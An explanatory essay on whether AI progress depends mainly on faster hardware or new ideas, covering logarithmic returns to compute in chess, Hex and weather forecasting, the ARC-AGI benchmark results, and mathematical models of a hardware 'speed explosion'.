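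They also describe a case that complicates McCarthy's claim that current ideas are not enough. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers have devised algorithms that approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. In that limited sense, a brute-force recipe for general intelligence now exists. It is useless in practice because it needs very rapidly growing compute to produce linear gains in intelligence. Whether current ideas are enough therefore depends on how much hardware one assumes, and a billion-fold increase may be far too little.

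### The sped-up dog

A chess program can use extra speed to look further ahead, but some minds might gain much less from it. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". He thought it was profoundly different from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than extra speed.

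Vinge still thought hardware mattered. He based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the hardware trend, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought thinking machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. People who cite his example of a sped-up dog's mind often omit his caveat that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind before speeding it up.

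In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against the expectation that faster chips will produce superhuman AI. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, and human intelligence depends on years of experience and training that a higher clock speed may not replace. Walsh granted that faster computers had helped AI by letting programs learn sooner and from more data.

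That concession weakens the analogy. Speeding up a dog's brain wouldn't make it larger, but AI developers can use faster hardware to train a larger model, which is a kind of rewiring. The analogy is fair for running a finished model faster but poor for using the same hardware to train a new one.

Other replies are less convincing. *The Singularity May Be Near*, a 2017 response to Walsh, points out that most intelligence tests are timed, so faster thinking would raise the score. This is true for a person who could solve more problems with more time, but a dog would score nothing however long it had. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two better answers. An AI might represent problems in more powerful ways as well as think faster, and researchers might one day copy a human brain in software, so that the speed-up starts from human-level intelligence. A mind running a million times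 faster than ours would do over 2,700 years of thinking in a day. But someone would first have to build the human-level mind, and McCarthy complained that nobody knew how to do that.

### Where the human work went

In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks argued that AI researchers had moved their ingenuity elsewhere without reducing the need for it. He was replying to Sutton, who had argued a week earlier that general methods with more computing beat built-in human knowledge, which seemed to leave little role for human ideas.

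Brooks's main example was image recognition. The successful programs were convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computing. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of training images, because the colour a camera records has a complicated relationship to the colour of the object.

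Brooks counted collecting and labelling better images as building in knowledge too. People also choose each network's structure and how it trains. He wanted any comparison of methods to include all this labour, along with the electricity. He wrote that a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

One reader commented on the post that both men were right. The reader thought the difficulty was building in knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this, and designers can use it in almost any vision program, whereas someone who writes rules for stop signs has to start again for speed-limit signs. So even under Sutton's lesson, people still have to find the ideas that let a program use more computing.

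The pace of AI then depends partly on how long such ideas take to develop. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks estimated that going from first research to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer. Neural networks took about sixty years. Once an idea works, he wrote, people often rush to develop it, and major improvements arrive about every six months. On this account, AI would advance in short bursts separated by long waits, rather than along the smooth curves that people draw for hardware.

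But the dates in Brooks's own example also fit the hardware view. He says researchers had good convolutional networks, and a way to train them, about twenty years before such networks overtook other vision programs in 2012. He credits the breakthrough to a new idea, using many more layers. Someone on Moravec's side would answer that researchers couldn't train that many layers until they had fast enough computers.

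Household robots support the ideas view better. Brooks reported in 2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around nearly every American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. That is well short of the chore robot Moravec had forecast for about 2010, even though computers have long been fast enough by his estimate. Brooks has a stake in the subject because he has founded robot companies, but he also knows the problem well, since one of those companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The obstacle may also lie partly in hands, sensors and motors, which neither faster chips nor better algorithms would fix.

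### A requirement that keeps falling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since around 2000, put the ideas view in its most general form. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagined a conversation with Moravec in 1988 and argued that the date of AGI depends on three things. One is how much computing power people have. Another is how much they know about building minds. The last is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible when

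H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the available hardware, K is knowledge, R is the hardware required given that knowledge, and t is time. Forecasters can plot H. Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about the other two, and that ignorance of either was enough to ruin a forecast. Since knowledge accumulates, R must fall every year and will eventually cross the rising line of H, but nobody can say when.

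Yudkowsky rejected the human brain as a guide to R. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argued that they use computation just as differently. McCarthy had made a related point in 1976, when he wrote that evolution could not reach every possible design.

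Yudkowsky was confident that a mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain can perform only about a hundred consecutive steps in half a second, with huge numbers of neurons working at once. A computer can perform a billion steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is not generally possible, so some tasks should take a computer fewer operations than they take a brain. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. This is weaker support, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing needless operations.

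Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec reasonably argues that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power shouldn't find the job much harder. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic the supercomputers of the day should already match the agility and vision of spiders. He was less fair to Moravec's forecast. His imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI around 2010, but in *Mind Children* (1988) the real Moravec expected a supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 machine to have it by 2030. The later date fits Moravec's view that AI would arrive when the hardware was cheap.

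Bostrom argues that hardware growth soon makes up for errors in the brain estimate, and the same argument applies to R. A forecaster who underestimates the requirement a thousandfold is 17 years too early if available hardware grows 1.5 times a year, but only three years too early if effective compute grows tenfold a year. This argument works as long as the true requirement is finite and not absurdly large. If current methods could never produce AGI at any scale people can build, which is McCarthy's doubt about sufficiency, then R is effectively infinite until someone has a new idea, and hardware growth doesn't help.

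### How the dispute looks with hindsight

Yudkowsky was mainly arguing against a forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated the compute needed for AGI in several ways, some of them based on the brain, and worked out when developers would be able to afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, as Alexander recounted in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky expected it sooner.

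By February 2026, Alexander no longer thought the 2050s were a plausible central estimate for AGI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from assuming that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. An analyst who put the newer growth rates into a later version of the model got a forecast of AGI in 2030. The comparison shows how much the forecast depended on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress, though a forecast isn't evidence that AGI will arrive on time.

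Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late, and better methods were a large part of the reason. But he had also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander saw no sign of one. The new ideas had mostly worked like extra compute, so forecasters could have included them as a growth rate.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by having them work longer on each problem before answering. The essay treats this as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter objected that the extra working time soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training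 for long. Both sides agree that something other than larger training runs sped up progress, but they disagree about whether the change was big enough to count as a new approach. Yudkowsky never specified how big it had to be, which makes this part of his argument hard to test.

### Tests designed to resist scale

Some prominent researchers still think current methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves and use it to plan. He objects to the kind of program, and could do so no matter how much computing power it had.

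François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, created a test of the ideas view. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and introduces a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Because every puzzle uses a different rule, Chollet hoped that memorising more examples would not help much.

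Models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive environments that the solver has to figure out by acting in them. Humans can solve every environment. The table gives the best scores the foundation published in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

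| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), provider's harness | 99.9% |

These results are evidence against the view that AI would need decades of new ideas to pass such tests. They also rule out better chips as the main cause, because computing per dollar, at a growth rate of 1.5 times a year, rose only about 1.2 times from March to September.

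We can't tell from these scores whether new ideas or larger budgets made the difference, because the three models come from two companies and differ in training compute, methods and data. Once the foundation had released the test, developers could also train their models on environments of the same type, which would raise scores without making the models better at learning in general. To separate these causes, someone would have to train models by the same method with different amounts of compute, then by different methods with the same amount, and give them all the same test under the same conditions.

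The two September scores are closer to a controlled comparison because they came from the same model. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, records what has happened and carries out the model's actions. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure because its standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. Switching harnesses added 37 percentage points without further training, which is a large effect for an idea about record-keeping. But a model that keeps better track of its work may also work for longer. Unless both runs used the same inference compute, some of the gain could have come from extra computing.

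## The case that exponential hardware buys only steady gains

Many sceptics of runaway AI progress accept that faster computers make AI better, but think the returns are logarithmic, with each doubling of computing power adding the same amount of capability. On this view, AI improves at a steady pace while hardware grows exponentially, and AI progress speeds up only if the doublings come more often.

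In the second post of his series *Singularity Skepticism*, published on the Princeton CITP blog on 4 January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued that exponential improvements in hardware produce only steady gains in AI capability. He plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and got an almost straight line lasting more than thirty years. Ratings rose by only about 50 points a year, although computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Because both were improving, his graph doesn't show how much of the rise came from hardware. His conclusion also depends on how much improvement in skill a rating point represents.

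### How chess ratings work

The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win earns one point and a draw half a point. The share of the points that player A should expect against player B is

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal players expect 50 percent each, and a player rated 100 points higher expects 64 percent.

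Suppose a program gains 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles in speed, about what the designers of Deep Blue expected. Ten doublings add 600 points. The exponent in the formula is then −600/400 = −1.5, and 10^−1.5 is 0.032, so the faster version's expected score against the original is 1/1.032, or 97 percent.

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Rating gain | Expected score against the original | Points won for each point lost |
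|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 60 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 300 | 85% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

With one doubling every two years, this program gains 30 points a year, enough that after twenty years it beats its old self almost every time. Steady gains can also make a program stronger than every human player. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, and programs took about 49 years to cross that range, gaining a little over 40 points a year.

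### Five fields that use a lot of computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern outside chess. In five fields, they collected records of how well computer systems performed and how much computing power they used. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

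| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | Temperature error | About 0.33°F lower | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

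"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concluded that chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration need exponential growth in computing power to get linear improvements. Progress was steady because computing power grew exponentially, by 38 to 145 percent a year.

Weather forecasting is the most useful of the five for testing the logarithmic view, because degrees of error are a more natural unit than rating points. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts by NOAA, the American weather agency, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Improvement is slow partly because forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Based on the fitted lines, NOAA needs about 700 times the computing power to make a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day one.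 At the rate its computing power grew, gaining those two days took about sixteen years.

The evidence for the other two practical fields is much thinner. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. Two of those were DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which also introduced new methods. For oil, they dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were too sparse or looked wrong. The BP figure is also hard to take at face value. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by some 228 points. The analysis avoids that impossible result only by assuming that drilling also got harder by 14 points a year.

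The shares of variation in the table are also easy to misread as the effect of computing alone. When researchers relate performance only to computing power, the fitted line includes the effects of anything else that improved alongside it. Chess programmers found better algorithms while computers got faster, and forecasters gained satellites and radar. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they describe the contribution of computing as implicitly including the algorithm changes needed to use it.

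"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" gives two arguments, separate from the correlation, that computing caused the improvement. First, engineers in these fields run experiments. NOAA, for example, can test the value of a faster computer by letting a forecast run for two hours instead of one. Second, owners kept spending more on computing even as it became cheaper, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't help. Both arguments show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 88 percent of the progress in chess.

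The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which means doubling the computing raises measured performance by between 1 and 8 percent. The power laws fitted about as well as logarithms in most fields, and better in Go, where they explained 63 percent of the variation instead of 49. A power law with such a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm over the range of the data. On either curve, each improvement takes far more computing than the last.

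That makes AI progress sensitive to the price of hardware. If computing stops getting cheaper, each tenfold increase in computing costs ten times as much, and Thompson and colleagues expect this to slow progress in many fields. Both views imply that AI improves more slowly when chips do, but on the logarithmic view it is also very hard to make up the difference by spending more.

### Changing only the hardware

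With games, researchers can keep the program fixed and vary only the machine, which historical records seldom allow. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine. He then worked out which older computers could have examined that many. By his estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a good desktop computer from 1994, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

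He repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), halving the computation at each step. The results for single steps were noisy, so the table groups the steps in threes, each group covering an eightfold increase in computation.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,100 to 273,100 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
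| 273,100 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

The gain in the last column shrinks to less than a tenth of what it was, whereas purely logarithmic returns would keep it constant. Chess players on internet forums often quote a gain of 70 points per doubling, but this held for Stockfish 8 only in the middle of the range. Houdini 3 kept gaining at that rate up to about 4 million positions per move, so the point where returns fall off depends on the program.

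The straight line in Felten's graph therefore comes from a succession of programs, not from faster hardware running one fixed program. As each program gained less from faster hardware, programmers replaced it with a better one. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating while examining fewer than 140,000 positions per move, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million per second. The comparison is rough because Kasparov earned his rating against humans and Stockfish against other programs, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the ratings were well off.

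Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a fuller comparison in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, with old and new programs running on old and new machines. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, which gave almost no information about how far behind it was. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he used two more closely matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older program needed about 32 times the computation to play as well as the newer one, but a good desktop processor had become only eight times faster in those eight years.

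That eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, or 63 per doubling. This closed half of the gap between the programs according to an independent rating list, and 30 percent according to the Stockfish team's own tests, which tend to exaggerate differences. Better programming accounted for the rest. Hippke tested only very fast games, and the result covers one family of programs over eight years. Still, 30 to 50 percent is far below the 88 percent that Thompson and colleagues found from historical records, and Hippke's experiment did separate the effects of hardware and programming.

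### Hex, from random play to perfect play

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a cleaner experiment on training, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the experiment because its rules are simple, the board can be any size, and the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, using a search through possible moves. He varied the size of the networks and how long they trained, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had them play each other. For each amount of training compute, he took the best rating any network had reached.

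The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. With very little compute, the programs play no better than chance. After that, they gain about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reach perfect play and the curve flattens. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

In the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the same result comes from a much simpler contest, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player who draws 200 numbers against an opponent's 100 will have the highest number two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that a Hex program may similarly have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy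 wins, but he thought the match might be a coincidence.

Jones also found that a program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search during a game. Both training and search compute had diminishing returns in rating points.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the programs' ratings also rose with the logarithm of compute. Playing mainly against similar programs can distort a program's rating, so Neumann and Gros recalculated the ratings for networks of different sizes using only games involving solvers, which can work out the best move. The result was almost identical.

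### Elo is itself a logarithm

Several of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. They had a point, because equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor. A player with a 400-point rating lead wins ten game points for each one it loses, and a player with an 800-point lead wins a hundred.

Felten agreed about the mathematics. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he described a rating called "ExpElo", which gives exactly the same predictions as Elo but uses the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference. Chess programs improved linearly in Elo but exponentially in ExpElo. He still thought Elo was the natural measure of skill, because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

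Elo is convenient for chess players, but dividing a scale into equal classes doesn't make the steps equal in any deeper sense. The odds scale is better in one respect, because it has a true zero, a player who always loses, so "twice as strong" means twice the odds against any opponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) uses this scale to describe the board-game results as power laws in playing strength.

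But the objection doesn't show that capability keeps pace with hardware. If a program gains g Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute C, its odds against a fixed opponent grow in proportion to C^(g/400). The odds keep pace with compute only if g is at least 400. The table applies this conversion to each result, assuming compute doubles every two years.

| Result | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Years for the odds to double |
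|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, least computation | 900 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Go (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| Chess (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| Chess (Deep Blue's designers) | 200 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Stockfish 8, most computation | 69 | 0.17 | 11.6 |

On the odds scale, the historical records for chess and Go show exponential growth at somewhat more than half the pace of computing power. Hex programs improved faster than their training compute grew, at least until they approached perfect play. Stockfish 8's gains far outpaced the growth in its computing power at first, but later fell far behind it. So the readers were right that progress in chess need not count as linear, and Felten was right that it lagged behind the growth in computing. No single exponent fits even one program over its whole range.

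The odds scale has its own weakness in that a small difference in play can produce enormous odds, since a game has only one winner. Strong chess programs almost never make clear mistakes, so a slightly better program could eventually beat a human in every game without understanding chess vastly better. Most useful work has no opponent, so an employer would care more about the quality of the result than about who would win a contest.

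A program can't improve past perfect play on either scale. Felten reported an estimate that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3600, and in 2018 he expected chess programs to level off within a few years. By July 2021 Stockfish was rated 3547 on one list, and a newer version was rated 3745 on another list, for faster games. Ratings from different lists aren't comparable, so these figures don't settle whether he was right. But there must be a ceiling, and as programs approach it their gains shrink whatever hardware they run on.

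### Why searching gets expensive

When a program works by searching, we can expect logarithmic returns from faster hardware, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each step ahead. As a result, even a thousandfold speed-up lets a chess program look no more than about four moves further. If each extra move of depth added the same number of rating points, the rating would rise by a fixed amount with every doubling of speed.

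Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence in general. They use a measure called the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. A brute-force approximation of AIXI, their ideal agent, needs very rapidly growing compute to make linear gains on this measure.

This is because the number of explanations such a program would have to consider grows exponentially with their length. If it tries every program that might be producing what it observes, it has to test 2^n candidates that are n bits long. Allowing explanations one bit longer roughly doubles the work, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes room for only about ten more bits.

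This supports logarithmic returns for the crudest possible method, which no company uses to build AI. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers have more sophisticated approximations and are still improving them. They also acknowledge that the measure, an average over all computable tasks, may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A system could do well on those tasks and still have a low score, and its returns to compute could follow a different curve.

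### From games to general ability

Chess may overstate how much faster hardware helps. If programs in other fields lack knowledge more than speed, as Hanson suggested in reply to Moravec, faster machines might help them even less. Thompson and colleagues suggest that their finding holds widely because so much of science and engineering relies on finer approximations and deeper searches. That reasoning is sound for simulation but applies less clearly to writing a contract or designing an experiment, where nobody has a comparable record.

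Games may understate what faster hardware can do, because the task never changes. A chess program on a faster machine still only plays chess, whereas a general system might become able to do something new. In oil exploration, for example, computers in the late 1970s were too slow to model complex underground structures in three dimensions. By 1982 they were fast enough, and Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70 percent for wells drilled with three-dimensional models, against 30 to 35 percent without them. Some of that difference may come from where companies choose to use the method, but a smooth logarithmic curve would describe such a threshold poorly.

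Jones looked for sudden jumps in how well programs played Hex, but performance rose smoothly with compute, with no sign of a point at which the programs gained some key insight. He warned that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Because people use language models for many kinds of work, the scaling laws of those models are more direct evidence about general systems than results from any board game.

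Felten was particularly interested in the task of designing better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Felten replied that this depends on how much greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence at time T grows roughly as T × log T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line. He thought this kind of growth very plausible but admitted that nobody could know. The philosopher David Thorstad reached a related conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that forecasts of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not supported well enough.

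However, Felten's result depends on how the rate of improvement changes with intelligence. If the rate is directly proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows as the square of time. Deep Blue's designers expected that square-root exponent for winning odds in chess, but chess ratings can't show which relationship applies to designing computers and AI systems, because they measure how well a program plays, not how well it could design a better one.

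## The case that AI would outrun the hardware trend

Felten's reply to Good depended on how much better a more intelligent machine would be at designing machines, which nobody has measured. Another argument depends only on speed. If AI systems design computer chips and also run on them, each faster chip lets those systems do more design work in a year, so the next chip arrives sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers called this loop a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Hardware improvement would accelerate, and AI would outpace the old hardware trend.

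### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky (1996) argued in a mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, that computer power doubles every two years, and that once AIs do the research, it would double every two years of the AIs' own working time. Each doubling would make the AIs twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. Computer power would therefore go to infinity four years after AI researchers match human ones.

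To see where the four years come from, suppose that the AI designers start at human speed and need two years of their own time for each doubling. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then move to the new machines, where they do two years' work in one year, and after the next doubling they do it in six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

The series never ends, but its sum never passes four, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years.

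| Years since AI matched human designers | Speed, doubling every two calendar years | Speed, doubling every two years of the designers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no limit |

The same contrast appears in the growth equations. If s is speed and t is time in years, ordinary exponential growth follows

ds/dt = ks

with k = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, for a doubling every two years. Designers who run s times as fast fit s years of work into each calendar year, which multiplies the right-hand side by s again:

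ds/dt = ks², so s = 1 / (1 − kt)

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, however large k is, but here the percentage growth rate rises along with speed, and speed becomes infinite at t = 1/k, or 2.9 years. This is earlier than in the series because in the equation designers benefit from every small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

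Chalmers did not take the infinity literally, since the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. He thought human brains were probably not close to those limits, so AI could still become far faster than we are. He didn't use the argument to predict when AI would arrive, because he thought software was the bigger obstacle. Two days after his message, Yudkowsky announced a web page on the subject, *Staring Into the Singularity*. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky later marked the page obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

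### A growing community of researchers

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, had published a fuller model eleven years before Yudkowsky's message. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that AI would add researchers rather than make each one faster. In his model c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and the human community alone has size 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers:

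dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

According to the first equation, spending adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, a larger community makes computing get cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone doubled price-performance every four years, which makes A about 0.17. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the model again reaches infinity at a finite date for any spending above zero. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, R is 1 and that date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth just over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the later growth comes from cheaper computing.

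Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the computer science community. He expected all 10,000 to cost a total of $100 million by 2025. In his equations, spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years, if someone had solved the software problem. He thought the infinity showed that the equations would break down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. His critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. This had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

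His version doesn't require higher serial speed, provided that the research divides well among parallel chips. Solomonoff was optimistic that it would. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew. Economists often assume the opposite about human researchers, because many people working on the same problem duplicate each other's work.

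### How much harder each doubling gets

Hanson suggested to Yudkowsky that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that a speed explosion would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. This is wrong, because each step takes longer if difficulty grows faster than speed.

Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes m times as much work as the one before. The designers work twice as fast after each doubling, so each interval is m/2 times as long as the last. If m is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If m is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down. The intervals shrink only if m is below 2, and speed then becomes infinite after 4/(2 − m) years. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same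 threshold for an AI that improves its own software.

The next day, Hanson asked for a better argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. William Kitchen, another list member, pointed out that the number of chip designers had grown considerably over the decades. The industry had therefore never shown that a fixed amount of work produces each doubling.

Thorstad reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad takes the decline as evidence against runaway growth, because even a small drop in productivity compounds over many cycles.

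But difficulty rising at the historical rate would hardly slow a speed explosion, because the designers' speed compounds too. With a doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so an eighteen-fold increase means each took about 14 percent more effort than the last. Putting m = 1.14 into the formula moves the infinity from 4 years to 4.7. After ten doublings, the next one would take nearly four times as much work as the first, but the designers would be working 1,024 times as fast.

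It could rise much faster in the future. Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that the heat from packing them more tightly is hard to remove, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. If m went above 2 near the physical limits, the loop would slow from there. The historical figures count spending on equipment as well as researchers' labour, and faster thinking does not make equipment run faster.

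### The part of the cycle that thinking can't shorten

Manufacturing the chips also takes time. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and a new generation may need new machines or a new plant, which can take years to build. If part of the two-year cycle stays fixed, the intervals between doublings shrink towards the length of that part instead of towards zero, in line with Amdahl's law. The table assumes that everything else in the cycle speeds up in proportion to the designers, and that difficulty stays constant.

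| Part of the two-year cycle that stays fixed | Doublings within ten years | Speed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited, by year 4 | no limit |
| 3 months | 26 | 67 million times |
| 1 year | 8 | 256 times |
| 21 months | 5 | 32 times |
| All 24 months | 5 | 32 times |

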